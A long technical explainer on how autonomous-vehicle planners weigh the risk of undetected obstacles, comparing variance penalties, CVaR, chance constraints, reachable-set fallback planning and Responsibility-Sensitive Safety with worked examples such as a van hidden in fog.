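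Speed differences affect how severe a rear-end crash is. *Analyzing speed-difference impact on freeway joint injury severities of Leading-Following vehicles* (Wang, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,980 two-vehicle rear-end crashes on freeways. Injuries were least likely when the speeds differed by no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). If the traffic behind keeps to 105 km/h, the car in the small model is more than 10 mph slower once p is above about 0.06. The data include only crashes, so they can't be used to tell whether a slower car is more likely to be hit.

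Driverless taxis provide some evidence on that question. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024. In two-vehicle crashes, other vehicles struck Waymo's cars from behind 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human drivers. That is 40% lower, but there were only 13 such crashes, and the confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. There is no sign that Waymo's driving style attracts rear-end crashes in cities, but the study excluded freeways, where a car that slows for fog would differ most from the traffic around it.

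A moving car, even a slow one, is much easier to avoid than a stopped one. A driver who approaches from behind at 29.2 m/s, reacts in one second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 11 metres to avoid a car travelling at 23.2 m/s, 40 metres for one at 14.8 m/s, and 136 metres for a stationary one. In fog with 60 metres of visibility, the driver can comfortably avoid either of the moving cars.

If there really is a van, the car that kept its speed may be more dangerous to the driver behind. Suppose it brakes from 29.2 m/s at 8 m/s², and the driver behind is travelling at the same speed, takes one second to react and can brake at 7.4 m/s². That driver needs a gap of at least 34 metres to avoid hitting it. If both cars had already slowed to 19.2 m/s and the first then braked at 3.3 m/s², a gap of about 3 metres would be enough.

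## Other measures of risk and what they do to speed

A planner that penalises variance can give up speed and get nothing in return. This is because an unusually good result adds to the variance just as a bad one does. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an object ahead and the planner has two actions to choose from, with α = 0.5:

| Action | Road clear | Object there | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
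| A | −10 | −20 | −11 | 9 | −15.5 |
| B | 0 | −20 | −2 | 36 | −20 |

Plan B is as good as plan A if the object is there and ten points better if it isn't, yet the planner picks A because A's two results are closer together. Plan A could be to slow down and then regain speed before reaching the fog, which loses time without making any stop less violent.

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* rules this out with an axiom called monotonicity. If one option costs at least as much as another in every outcome, a measure of risk must not rate it as safer. In the paper's example, one of two cars costs less to run in both sunshine and rain.

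The fault appears when the gap between the two results exceeds 1/(2αp), because any improvement on the clear road then lowers the score. With p = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the limit is 10 points, and B has a gap of 20. With α = 0.01, as in the main Qualcomm tests, the limit is 500, so the fault doesn't appear in the example where keeping speed loses 0 or 100 points. With α = 0.1, the limit is 50, and keeping speed scores −100. An action that loses 50 points on a clear road and still loses 100 if the object is there would score higher, at −77.5. Without the paper's cost weights, it isn't clear whether the fault affected the Qualcomm run with α = 0.1.

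### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, counts only the bad end of the range. It is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Let β be that fraction. (Many papers call it α, and some state the complement, so that CVaR "at 95%" averages the worst 5%.)

An older measure, value at risk, is the loss that outcomes exceed with a probability of at most β. If β is 10% and the chance of a van is 9%, the van counts toward CVaR but not toward value at risk, however bad the crash would be. According to *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, switched from value at risk to CVaR for market risk in 2014.

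For the van in the fog, let L₁ be the loss if the object is there and L₀ the smaller loss if the road is clear. If p is at least β, every outcome in the worst fraction includes an object, and CVaR is simply L₁. If p is smaller than β, the worst fraction contains all the outcomes with an object and enough clear ones to make up the rest:

CVaR = (p·L₁ + (β − p)·L₀) / β

In the choice between keeping speed (a loss of 100 or 0) and slowing down (20 or 10), this gives

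CVaR_keep = 100p/β

CVaR_slow = (20p + 10(β − p))/β = 10 + 10p/β

Slowing down has the lower CVaR if p is above β/9. With β = 1, CVaR is the average over all outcomes, so the planner is risk-neutral and slows down when p is above 0.111. The threshold falls to 0.056 with β = 0.5, which is almost the same as with a variance penalty with α = 0.01, and to 0.011 with β = 0.1.

β is a fraction of outcomes and, unlike α, has no units, so changing the scale of the costs does not move these switching points. CVaR also satisfies monotonicity, so A would never rank as better than B by this measure.

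### Choosing the tail fraction

As long as the object makes every action worse, a CVaR planner behaves exactly like a risk-neutral one that believes the presence probability is p/β, up to a maximum of 1. That makes it easy to apply CVaR to the small model that weighs delay against hard braking. With a sensor range of 60 metres and a desired speed of 105 km/h, the model's best speeds in km/h are:

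| Presence probability p | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 105 | 105 | 101 |
| 0.001 | 105 | 101 | 83 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 83 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 53 | 53 |

Robotics papers commonly use a β of 5% or 10%, and at those values a 1 in 10,000 chance of a van makes almost no difference to the speed. In the keep-speed or slow-down example, a planner facing a p of 0.00009 slows down only if β is below about 0.0008, which means planning for the worst 1 in 1,200 outcomes.

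A drawback of such a small β is that the planner treats the object as certain once p reaches β, so further increases in p don't change the speed. With β = 0.0008, the car would do 53 km/h whether the chance of a van was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5. A better detector that cut the probability from 0.1 to 0.01 would not let the car go any faster. So a designer needs to know roughly what values p will take before choosing β, and a single β is unlikely to suit both an empty motorway and a street lined with delivery vans.

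The weight of 0.1 in the Qualcomm paper can also be read as a form of risk aversion. If the true presence probability is 0.00009, a risk-neutral planner that uses 0.1 instead makes the same choices as a CVaR planner that uses the true probability and a β of 0.0009.

### Limits on the probability of failure

A chance constraint sets a maximum probability for some event and allows any plan that stays within that limit. For the car in fog, the natural rule is to keep the probability of being unable to stop below δ.

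With a fixed sensor range, this rule makes the permitted speed jump when p crosses the limit δ. On a slippery road with a range of 60 metres, the car can stop in time from 75 km/h or less. At any higher speed, the probability that it can't stop in time is p. If δ is 0.001 and p is 0.00099, the car may stay at 105 km/h. If p rises to 0.00101, it must slow to 75 km/h. Nobody can estimate p that precisely, and if the estimate drifts back and forth across δ, the car will repeatedly slow down and speed up by 30 km/h.

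The rule also doesn't account for how bad the failure is. On that slippery road, a car doing 80 km/h would hit the van at about 30 km/h, and one doing 105 km/h would hit it at about 75 km/h, but each counts as one failure. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* accepts chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as collisions but considers them unsuitable where the size of the loss matters. The size of the loss matters in collisions too, because the injuries depend on the speed.

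The sudden jump in speed comes partly from assuming that the sensor always detects the van within a fixed range and never beyond it. If the chance of having detected the van instead rises gradually as the car approaches, following the illustrative fog curve (50% at 60 metres), the highest permitted speed falls gradually as the prior chance of a van rises. The car fails to stop if the van is there and the sensor first detects it too late. With δ = 0.001 and full braking on a dry road, the highest permitted speed is 105 km/h for a prior of 0.002, 87 km/h for 0.01, and 63 km/h for 0.1.

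Wang and colleagues avoid sudden changes in another way, in simulations of a car approaching a crossing hidden by a parked truck. Their controller estimates the car's chance of getting through safely by simulating many approaches from its current position and speed, with emergency braking whenever a pedestrian comes into view. While that chance is above the target, the controller lets it fall only at a rate proportional to the surplus. With a target of 90%, a current chance of 95% and a constant of 0.5 per second, it may fall by at most 2.5 percentage points per second. The permitted rate shrinks to zero as the surplus runs out, so the car has to start slowing before its chance reaches the target. They allow some risk because a car that was allowed none might be unable to move until it had seen the whole hidden area.

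A limit on the risk of failure also needs a period of time. A planner that decides every half second makes 7,200 decisions an hour. If each decision carried a 1 in 10,000 risk, the most the limit allowed, and applied to a new stretch of road, the chance of at least one failure in an hour would be 51%.

Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025), in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, compared different ways of applying a limit on collision risk. They simulated an autonomous articulated lorry and a human-driven one approaching a crossing without priority rules, each 15 metres away and travelling at 20 km/h. At the start, the human driver was equally likely to brake or carry on. The planner added up the probabilities of all the futures in which the lorries came within about 0.6 metres of each other, regardless of how much closer they got, and had to keep the total below 5%.

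| How the planner applied the limit | Crossed first without a violation | Came too close |
|---|---|---|
| To each time step separately | 50.0% | 4.9% |
| To the whole plan | 47.6% | 1.7% |
| To each of the other driver's decisions | 0% | 0% |
| No violation allowed in any possible future | 0% | 0% |

Each row covers 10,000 simulated runs. Applying the limit to each decision was as restrictive as allowing no violations, because braking and carrying on each had a probability far above 5% at the moment of choice. With the same 5% limit, the lorry therefore went first either about half the time or never, depending on how the limit was applied. The planner could see the other lorry and knew the true odds of each decision, so it could respect the limit much more easily than it could with an undetected van.

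### When the probability itself is uncertain

These rules all take p as given, but the prior and the detection probability used to calculate it may both be badly wrong. A planner can allow for this by considering a range of values for p and choosing a speed based on the worst of them. In the keep-speed or slow-down example, if p could be anything from 0.005 to 0.15, the planner uses 0.15 and slows down. A risk-neutral planner with a single estimate of 0.02 would keep its speed.

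*An Efficient Risk-aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving* (Zhang, Pantazis and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a car turning left across the path of another, which may yield or keep going. Its method, branching predictive control, computes one shared set of initial controls and then a separate continuation for each thing the other car might do. Only the shared part has to suit every possibility, so the car doesn't have to drive as if the other one will certainly keep going.

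Normally, the planner would weight the branches by their estimated probabilities. Zhang and colleagues instead have it minimise its cost under the worst-case probabilities, where each branch's probability can be at most 1/β times its estimate and the total must remain 1. A lower β represents less trust in the estimates. At β = 1 the planner uses them unchanged, and at β = 0 any probabilities are allowed.

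This is equivalent to CVaR, because averaging over the worst fraction β of outcomes gives the same answer as a worst-case average in which each probability may be up to 1/β times too low. A more practical way to choose β is therefore to estimate how many times too low p might be. For instance, a β of 0.03 would cover the error in the example with easy and hard vans, where treating 44 frames as independent made p about 30 times too low.

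Zero divided by any positive β is still zero, so changing β cannot correct an estimate of zero, such as the one that led Chen and colleagues' simulated car to hit a hidden pedestrian. It also cannot account for a hazard that the designer left off the list of scenarios.

Zhang and colleagues also had to keep the calculation from cycling. If the planner improves the plan for one branch, the other may become the worse of the two, so the opponent shifts weight to it and the planner reverses its changes. To prevent this, they add a term that pulls the weights towards equality and fades as the calculation proceeds. The example of the van in the fog doesn't need this term, because the branch with the van is worse under every plan.

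### Plans that the planner later rejects

A rule for choosing under risk is time-consistent if a plan it selects now is still the best by that rule when the time comes to carry it out. Minimising the CVaR of the total loss is not time-consistent.

Suppose that one in ten foggy stretches produces a faint radar return, and that 5% of those stretches contain a van. The stretches without a return are all clear, and the planner loses nothing on them. The other losses are the same as before. The planner uses β = 0.1 and has to decide what to do if it gets a return. The table gives the CVaR of each response.

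| Response to a faint return | Judged before entering the fog | Judged after the return |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 5 | 50 |
| Slow down | 10.5 | 15 |

Before the return arrives, the stretches with a return make up the whole of the worst 10%, so the rule averages over all of them, and keeping speed looks better. Once the return arrives, the rule considers only the worst 10% of those stretches. Half of that worst 10% contain a van, so slowing down looks better. The planner reverses its decision even though it had already allowed for the possibility of a return.

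The car may then have entered the fog faster than it would have if the planner had predicted its own reaction, so it has to brake harder. Replanning every half second doesn't solve this, because the value of the first action depends on what the planner predicts it will do afterwards. RA-QMDP has a related inconsistency. Its tree searches assume that the car will maximise its average result after the first action, but the planner subtracts the variance penalty again at the next decision.

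One answer is iterated CVaR, which applies the rule at every step instead of once to the total. The value of an action is its immediate cost plus the CVaR of the value at the next step, and the planner works backwards from the end. In the example, it first chooses to slow down after a faint return, which gives a CVaR of 15. For the earlier decision, before entering the fog, it takes the worst 10% of what could follow, which also gives 15. The two decisions agree, so the planner can choose its entry speed assuming it will slow down if it gets a return.

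The disadvantage is that caution compounds over time. With β = 0.1, each uncertain step can multiply the weight of an unlucky path by ten, so 15 steps can multiply it by 10¹⁵. This matters for an object that the car could miss several times in a row, because every miss is another unlucky step. To limit the total multiplier over 15 steps to ten, β would have to be about 0.86 at each step.

In *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) built the rule into two existing tree-search planners. They chose it mainly because the CVaR of a total cost is hard to compute step by step. They tested the planners on two standard problems: a pursuit game on a grid and a navigation task in which the quality of position readings depends on the robot's location. Over 200 episodes per planner with β = 0.1, the modified version of one planner had an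 iterated CVaR 17% and 35% lower than the ordinary version on the two problems. For the other planner, the reductions were 37% and 51%.

The modified planners were thus better at the measure they were designed to minimise, but the paper does not report how much average performance they lost. The scores are also rough, because they come from only five sampled successors at each step, so the "worst 10%" is just the worst of the five. Each planner had four seconds per decision, eight times the interval between decisions in the Qualcomm planner. Pariente and Indelman also prove a bound on the estimation error, but for ten steps at β = 0.1 it contains a factor of more than a billion, so it guarantees little in practice.

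### Driving tests with CVaR and risk budgets

Several recent studies apply CVaR to vehicles avoiding obstacles. In the three that follow, the vehicle has already detected the obstacle and is unsure only of its position or movement, so none of them tests the case where the sensors have missed an object.

In *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025) simulated a car whose path crossed those of up to three pedestrians. An ordinary controller computes a steering and acceleration command, and a safety filter changes it as little as possible to keep the car from closing in on a pedestrian too quickly. There are two such filters. The one that needs less computation treats each noisy position reading as correct. The other draws ten possible positions for the car and ten for the pedestrian, and limits the CVaR,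 an average over the worst 5% of the hundred combinations.

A monitor selects the filter by counting how many of the last five control steps had a safety margin below a set value. It allows a budget of bad steps because several good steps can make up for a bad one. With the settings in the main tests, one step in five may fall short by up to 3.8 times the margin required of a good step. When the budget is used up, the CVaR filter takes over. One version of the monitor counts every bad step, and the other switches only if the filter that needs less computation also fails to find a solution.

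The hardest test had three pedestrians whose reported positions could be wrong by up to 5 metres in each direction. Each controller had 300 runs.

| Safety filter | Runs without a collision | Average closest distance (m) | Computing time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper filter only | 67% | 6.3 | 22 |
| CVaR filter only | 98% | 11.3 | 56 |
| Switching after a failed solution | 94% | 7.1 | 24 |
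| Switching after any bad steps | 96% | 8.3 | 26 |

In a separate set of runs, the CVaR filter was active in only 1 to 3% of steps, but using it at the right moments achieved most of the benefit. The car avoided a collision in 94% of runs, which leaves 18 collisions in 300 runs, compared with about six when the CVaR filter was always on. The closest distances cover only the runs without a collision, which makes the part-time filter look safer than it was. The study measured how far the car strayed from its intended path, but not its speed or travel time, so it doesn't show how much the caution slowed the car's progress.

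*Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a second study from the same university, combined position estimates from a camera, a lidar and radio messages, and passed the result to a CVaR filter. With accurate GPS, both this filter and an ordinary one avoided the obstacle in all 100 simulated runs. With a GPS error of about half a metre, the ordinary filter succeeded in 67% of runs and the CVaR filter in 97%. Better sensor fusion without CVaR succeeded in 75%, so most of the gain came from CVaR.

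When the radio messages also had a bias of one metre, the ordinary filter's success rate rose to 92%, even though its information was worse. The paper does not explain this. The controller also avoided a moving obstacle when the team ran it on a full-size car. However, the method can fail to find a solution when the car is already very close to an obstacle. The paper excludes suddenly appearing obstacles and late detections as "rare and extreme scenarios", although late detection is the main danger for a car in fog.

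CVaR also depends on the probabilities that go into it. In *DR²-MPPI*, Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026) simulated a small robot vehicle, 80 centimetres long, on a roundabout with other traffic. The planner received new observations only every 0.4 seconds, so the old predictions it used in between were often slightly wrong. A planner that ignored risk collided in all 100 runs. With an added CVaR penalty for the worst 5% of predicted positions, it still collided in 52.

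Beklaryan and colleagues then allowed for errors in the predictions. They considered every distribution within a certain distance of the predicted one and derived an upper limit on the CVaR for the worst of them. This limit is the ordinary CVaR plus a constant, so using it has the same effect as keeping farther away from everything. In this test the extra distance was 1.88 metres, more than twice the length of the vehicle, and there were no collisions in 100 runs. The earlier CVaR planner also had no collisions when given a fixed margin of 1.88 metres, though it followed its route less closely. The team chose the size of the correction by trying different values in the same roundabout, so it might not suit another one.

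The planner estimated CVaR from ten predicted positions for each vehicle, so it treated the worst of the ten as the worst 5%. That can work for a vehicle the sensors are tracking, because all ten positions are for a vehicle that is there. But ten random scenarios would almost never include an undetected van that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being there, so the CVaR would nearly always be that of a clear road.

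## Planning as if a hazard were always there

A planner can assume that every place where a hidden road user could be is occupied, instead of using a probability that someone is there. It works out where each of these road users could go next and allows only motions from which the car can still stop safely. For the van in the fog, this means assuming an object at the edge of view with probability 1, and the stopping formula gives the speed. Junctions and parked vehicles take more work, because whatever they hide may be moving towards the car's path.

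### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every position that a road user could occupy after a given time. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, compute one for each edge of the car's view from which hidden traffic could enter the car's path. They imagine a vehicle that could be anywhere along that edge, with a range of possible headings and any speed from zero to 10% above the limit. They then calculate everywhere the vehicle could get to by accelerating, braking or swerving at up to 10 m/s², and everywhere it could get to by following the lanes on the map. The reachable set is the overlap of these two areas, because the vehicle has to obey both limits.

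On a road with a limit of 14 m/s (50 km/h), the imaginary vehicle can travel at 15.4 m/s. It could therefore cover almost 35 metres in the 2.25 seconds that the planner looks ahead. A car that can see less than 35 metres along the road it is about to join has to allow for a vehicle arriving within that time.

*OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) uses a simpler set that does not require lanes. It enlarges each hidden area in every direction by the distance a hidden obstacle could travel at top speed in the given time, plus a margin for the size of the robot and the obstacle. If a pedestrian can run at 3 m/s, the set extends six metres plus the margin beyond the hidden area after two seconds. Both methods include some positions that nobody could reach. This slows the car unnecessarily, but leaving out a reachable position would make the car unsafe.

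### The fallback manoeuvre

Orzechowski and colleagues' planner considers plans with two parts. The car follows a desired manoeuvre for the first 0.1 seconds, then carries out a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt at 4 m/s². The planner accepts a plan only if both parts stay clear of every reachable set. Otherwise it tries a more cautious first part. If no plan passes, the car carries out the fallback that the planner checked 0.1 seconds earlier.

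Safety then carries over from one step to the next. Suppose the car has a checked fallback now. Either the planner finds a new plan with its own fallback, or the car follows the old fallback and stops. In both cases the car still has a safe option at the next step, where the same argument applies. The car has to start in a safe state because the argument doesn't establish the first fallback.

Computing a plan takes time, so a new plan controls the car only after a delay, and the next plan only after another. Taş and Stiller therefore require a fallback to remain available for two planning delays. In their simulation, the two delays totaled 1.5 seconds, and the car drove at 35 km/h instead of the desired 50 km/h because its view was limited.

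A full stop isn't always safe. A car that halts halfway across a junction may be hit from the side, so a plan to cross or merge has to leave enough time before other traffic arrives. The braking rate also matters, because a gentle fallback takes longer, which gives the reachable sets more time to grow and leads the planner to reject more plans. A car limited to comfortable fallbacks therefore has to drive more slowly.

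Orzechowski and colleagues tested their planner at a simulated T-junction where a container hid the main road until the car was about two metres from it. With a planner that considered only visible vehicles, the car kept its speed for 2.1 seconds and then braked as hard as it could, too late to be sure of avoiding the vehicle that appeared. With their planner, which used reachable sets, the car slowed in advance and stopped in time. If no vehicle had appeared, it could have continued after slowing to about 2.4 m/s (9 km/h).

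A safety filter can run this kind of check separately from the planner, changing the planner's commands only when necessary. Kim and colleagues prove that their filter always has at least one permitted command, and that the robot avoids every hidden obstacle whose motion stays inside the predicted sets. The filter runs in milliseconds. If a new observation changes the sets abruptly, the filter has to check the robot's current state again, because the proof does not cover such changes.

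### What the guarantee assumes

The central assumption is perfect detection inside the field of view. Orzechowski and colleagues assume it out to 50 metres.

The planner must also assume a maximum speed for hidden traffic. In the T-junction example, a driver doing 20 m/s instead of 15.4 m/s would travel 45 metres in 2.25 seconds and could arrive from outside the reachable set. Raising the assumed maximum would account for this driver but would slow the autonomous car at every junction.

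Orzechowski and colleagues assume that other drivers obey the rules. They ignore hidden vehicles on roads without right of way, so their guarantee does not cover a driver who runs a stop sign. They also ignore traffic behind the car in its own lane, reasoning that the following driver would be to blame for a collision.

Finally, the car has to move and brake as the planner predicts. Wang and colleagues tested an existing planner based on reachable sets at their simulated crossing behind a parked truck. The car collided in 3, 5 and 9 of 50 runs from three starting points. They say this happened because the planner's model of the car's motion was not perfectly accurate.

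### Remembering which areas were empty

A planner with no memory treats every hidden area as if anything could be in it. Suppose a car can see 40 metres of an empty side road, and then a bus blocks the view. This planner has to assume that a fast vehicle is already at the junction. A planner that remembers the earlier view can infer that any vehicle must have come from more than 40 metres away. At 15.4 m/s, that vehicle would still be at least 24 metres away after one second. After 2.6 seconds it could have reached the junction, and the earlier view no longer helps.

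The planner tracks where hidden road users could be by expanding the previous set of possible positions to include everywhere they could have moved, then removing any position the sensors now show to be empty. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) does this on a grid and counts a whole cell as occupied if a hidden road user could have reached any part of it.

In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) measured how well remembering earlier frames rules out hidden hazards in eight scenes from Waymo's recorded driving data. They generated possible hidden vehicles and pedestrians, traced their movements backwards, and discarded those that would have been in plain view earlier. Extending the memory from one frame to 20 removed 18% of the possible vehicles and 22% of the possible pedestrians. They did not measure how much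 faster this would let a car drive.

A vehicle can also use past observations to limit how fast it assumes hidden traffic is moving. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) cites a method by Neel and Saripalli that updates this limit from successive observations. For example, if nothing has come out of a hidden 20-metre stretch for four seconds, anything that has been inside all that time has averaged less than 5 m/s.

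None of this helps much with the van in the fog, because the car has never observed the road beyond its sensor range, and a stationary van could have been there all along.

### The hill-crest experiment

The hill-crest simulation that Nyberg and colleagues reported in July 2026 shows how the timing of the safety check affects how the car drives. As before, the car's target speed is 15 m/s and its sensor range falls from 50 metres to 15. The road is clear in one version and has a stationary vehicle hidden behind the crest in the other.

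With braking at 5 m/s² and a planning delay of 0.2 seconds, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 25.5 metres to stop. With 15 metres of range, it must slow to about 11.3 m/s (41 km/h). The simulation compared three planners:

- The planner that ignored hidden objects could not stop in time. From exactly 15 m/s, the car would hit the stationary vehicle at about 37 km/h.
- The same planner with a safety filter drove normally for about two seconds. The filter then braked hard whether or not anything was there. On the clear road, the car accelerated rapidly afterwards until the filter restricted it again.
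- The planner that took the filter into account slowed down early, so the filter never had to intervene. It could still stop for the hidden vehicle.

The last planner took into account where the car's view would end. It discarded any plan that would leave the car without a fallback at a later step, then chose the remaining plan that scored best if no hidden vehicle appeared. The planner with only a filter had the same information about the crest but used it only when the fallback was about to become impossible. Much of the discomfort in worst-case driving may therefore come from applying the safety check too late.

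In this one-dimensional simulation, the car can only speed up or slow down along a single lane. There is no crossing traffic, and detection within sensor range is perfect. The experiment shows how the three designs differ, but not how well any of them would work on a real hill.

### Is worst-case planning too slow?

*I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) describes the usual complaint that planners based on reachable sets are hard to tune so that they don't disrupt traffic. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit. Their simulated car had to pass three large parked recreational vehicles with a gap of only 32.5 centimetres, while remaining able to stop for a pedestrian stepping out from behind any of them.

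| | Hidden pedestrians ignored | Moderate assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (km/h) | 30 | 17 | 7 |
| Average speed while passing (km/h) | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Travel time (s) | 16.8 | 29.1 | 76.0 |

The moderate assumptions are a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of one second and braking at 6.5 m/s². The extreme assumptions include sprinting pedestrians and black ice. Even under the moderate assumptions, the car slowed below walking pace at each parked vehicle, and its braking was extremely uncomfortable. The car still could not avoid every collision, since people can run faster than 1.6 m/s or step out of a parked car.

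Graubohm and colleagues deliberately chose a difficult street. A wider gap between the car and parked vehicles would give it more time before a pedestrian reached its path, and roof sensors could see over smaller vehicles. But many streets are narrow, and a car that drives very slowly past every parked van would delay the traffic behind it. They conclude that cities must either redesign such streets or accept that some collisions will happen, and that developers should not make this decision alone.

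One can answer the complaint by using memory and better speed limits to make the reachable sets smaller, or by checking whether a possible collision is really unavoidable. In six of eight scenes, Tan and colleagues found a hidden vehicle that would have hit the car if the car had kept to its plan, but that the car could have avoided by responding. Rejecting the plan because of these vehicles would have been too cautious. In the other two, their search found no hidden vehicle that would cause a collision without breaking traffic rules, but the search was limited and could have missed one.

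### How Responsibility-Sensitive Safety treats hidden traffic

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, avoids some of the slowness by ruling out behaviour defined as unreasonable. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that each rule pairs a condition, such as a minimum distance, with a proper response that the car must make when the condition no longer holds. The minimum distance allows for the worst case, in which the car accelerates as hard as it can until it responds.

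Under RSS, the car must assume that any hidden position may contain an object moving at any possible speed, unless that would be an "unreasonable situation". A situation is unreasonable if the hidden road user is travelling outside a set range of speeds, which depends on the location and the right of way, or if the situation could arise only after somebody had already broken the RSS rules.

The paper illustrates the second kind with a car following another on a motorway at 30 m/s. The car in front may swerve at the last moment and reveal a stopped vehicle. To be sure of stopping at 10 m/s², the following car would need a gap of 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds, and drivers often leave less. RSS lets the following car assume that the one in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. RSS rules out collisions only if everybody follows it, so if that assumption is wrong, the following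 car may hit the stopped vehicle without being responsible under the rules.

The rules of RSS are exact, but how cautiously the car treats the van in the fog depends mostly on the lowest speed that the designer considers reasonable for a hidden vehicle. If that speed is zero, the car must be able to stop within its sensor range. If the designer decides that nobody should be stationary on a motorway, the car may ignore the van and keep its speed.

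Graubohm and colleagues find RSS's treatment of pedestrians contradictory. The RSS documents call it too defensive to slow down at every obstruction in case a pedestrian is behind it. But they also say that a car is free of responsibility for a collision only if it stops accelerating when the pedestrian comes into view and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the pedestrian's. A car that brakes steadily almost to a standstill averages about half its initial speed. If the pedestrian is walking at 1.6 m/s, the car can therefore be going no faster than about 3.2 m/s (12 km/h) when the pedestrian appears, and the limit is lower once the car's response time is included.

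RSS also defines exposure time geometrically, as the first moment when nothing blocks the line of sight to an object, even if the detector takes longer to register it. *OnCue* (2026), a method for generating test scenes, requires an object to be visible for three consecutive frames within 80 metres but counts the first of those frames as the exposure time, so its definition excludes the time a weak detector needs too.

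### Limits on long-run risk

Another reply to the complaint is to accept a small risk instead of demanding none. In October 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed a controller that keeps the estimated chance of a safe crossing above a target, using a table calculated in advance from simulated approaches.

They prove that the method meets the target if the car starts with an acceptable risk and the controller can satisfy its limit at every step. The table compares the method with the planner based on reachable sets, at the crossing behind the truck. Each result covers 50 runs.

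| Starting distance and speed | Time, long-run risk (s) | Collisions, long-run risk | Time, reachable sets (s) | Collisions, reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 m, 2 m/s | 26.9 | 1 | 38.3 | 3 |
| 120 m, 6 m/s | 23.5 | 1 | 29.2 | 5 |
| 60 m, 2 m/s | 11.2 | 0 | 27.5 | 9 |

The long-run method was faster and had fewer collisions, but the comparison favours it. The simulations used to build its table had the same car and the same pattern of pedestrian arrivals as the test, whereas the other planner relied on an inaccurate model of the car. On a real street, the designer would have to estimate how often pedestrians step out, a prior that worst-case planning doesn't need.

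The tolerated risks of 5% and 10% are also far too high for real crossings. To show with 95% confidence that the risk from one starting state is below one in a million, the designer would need about three million simulated approaches without a collision. A table covering many positions and speeds would need that many for each entry, unless the designer had a more efficient way to estimate the probability of rare events.

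### When the car misses one object in ten

All the worst-case guarantees above assume that the detection probability, d, is 1 throughout the visible area. Suppose instead that d is 0.9, so the car has a 90% chance of detecting a stopped van by the time it has to start braking. At the highest speed the planner allows, the car will brake too late for one van in ten. The step-to-step argument doesn't help, because the planner checks each new fallback against sets that leave out the undetected van.

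If a van is there, the car has a 90% chance of stopping in time. To turn this into a risk per hour, the designer needs to know how often a van is there. If the car encounters one stopped vehicle every 2,000 kilometres and travels at 100 km/h, it would brake too late about once every 200 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no more than one accident per billion hours from sensing mistakes and other failures on the car's side. Late braking does not always end in a crash, but to meet that target, it could cause an accident in at most one of every five million cases.

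Even much rarer misses affect the risk of an accident. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), accidents were visibly more likely when perception failed 1 time in 1,000 than when it failed 1 time in 10,000, although the car's driving decisions were otherwise perfect.

Remembering earlier observations can make a missed detection worse. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian crossing the visible gap between two parked vans, the planner records the gap as empty and may then wrongly rule out a pedestrian behind the second van.

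Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the planner treat the outer part of its field of view as hidden. At their crest, reducing the range from 15 metres to 12 would lower the highest safe speed from 11.3 to 10 m/s. The speed reduction is much greater if detection fades gradually, as in the illustrative fog curve used earlier, where the chance of having detected a van is 50% at 60 metres. The speeds below assume a response time of 0.25 seconds.

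| Detection probability at the assumed edge | Assumed range (m) | Speed, braking at 4 m/s² (km/h) | Speed, braking at 8 m/s² (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 75 | 105 |
| 90% | 42 | 63 | 87 |
| 99% | 23 | 46 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 5 | 19 | 25 |

Going from 90% to 99% requires driving 17 km/h slower with comfortable braking, and going to 99.9% requires driving another 27 km/h slower. The curve never reaches 1, so no speed above zero restores the original guarantee.

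The vehicle would have to slow down much less if misses were independent from frame to frame. Suppose that d is 0.9 in each frame once the van is within 60 metres. The chance of missing the van in nine frames in a row would then be one in a billion. At 14 frames per second, this adds 0.57 seconds to the response time and lowers the comfortable speed from 75 to 68 km/h. But if one van in 100 is of a kind that the detector misses until it is very close, extra frames cannot bring the rate of late braking below 1%.

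Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose combining three independent sensing systems and following the majority. If the systems' errors are independent and each misses a danger with probability 0.1, at least two miss it with probability 0.028. Under the same assumption, reducing that probability to one in a billion would require each system to miss no more than about one danger in 55,000. They argue that the errors of cameras and lidars are still likely to be nearly independent in fog, because cameras tend to miss objects while lidars tend to report false ones. In Lee's fog tests, however, the lidar detector both missed objects and reported false ones.

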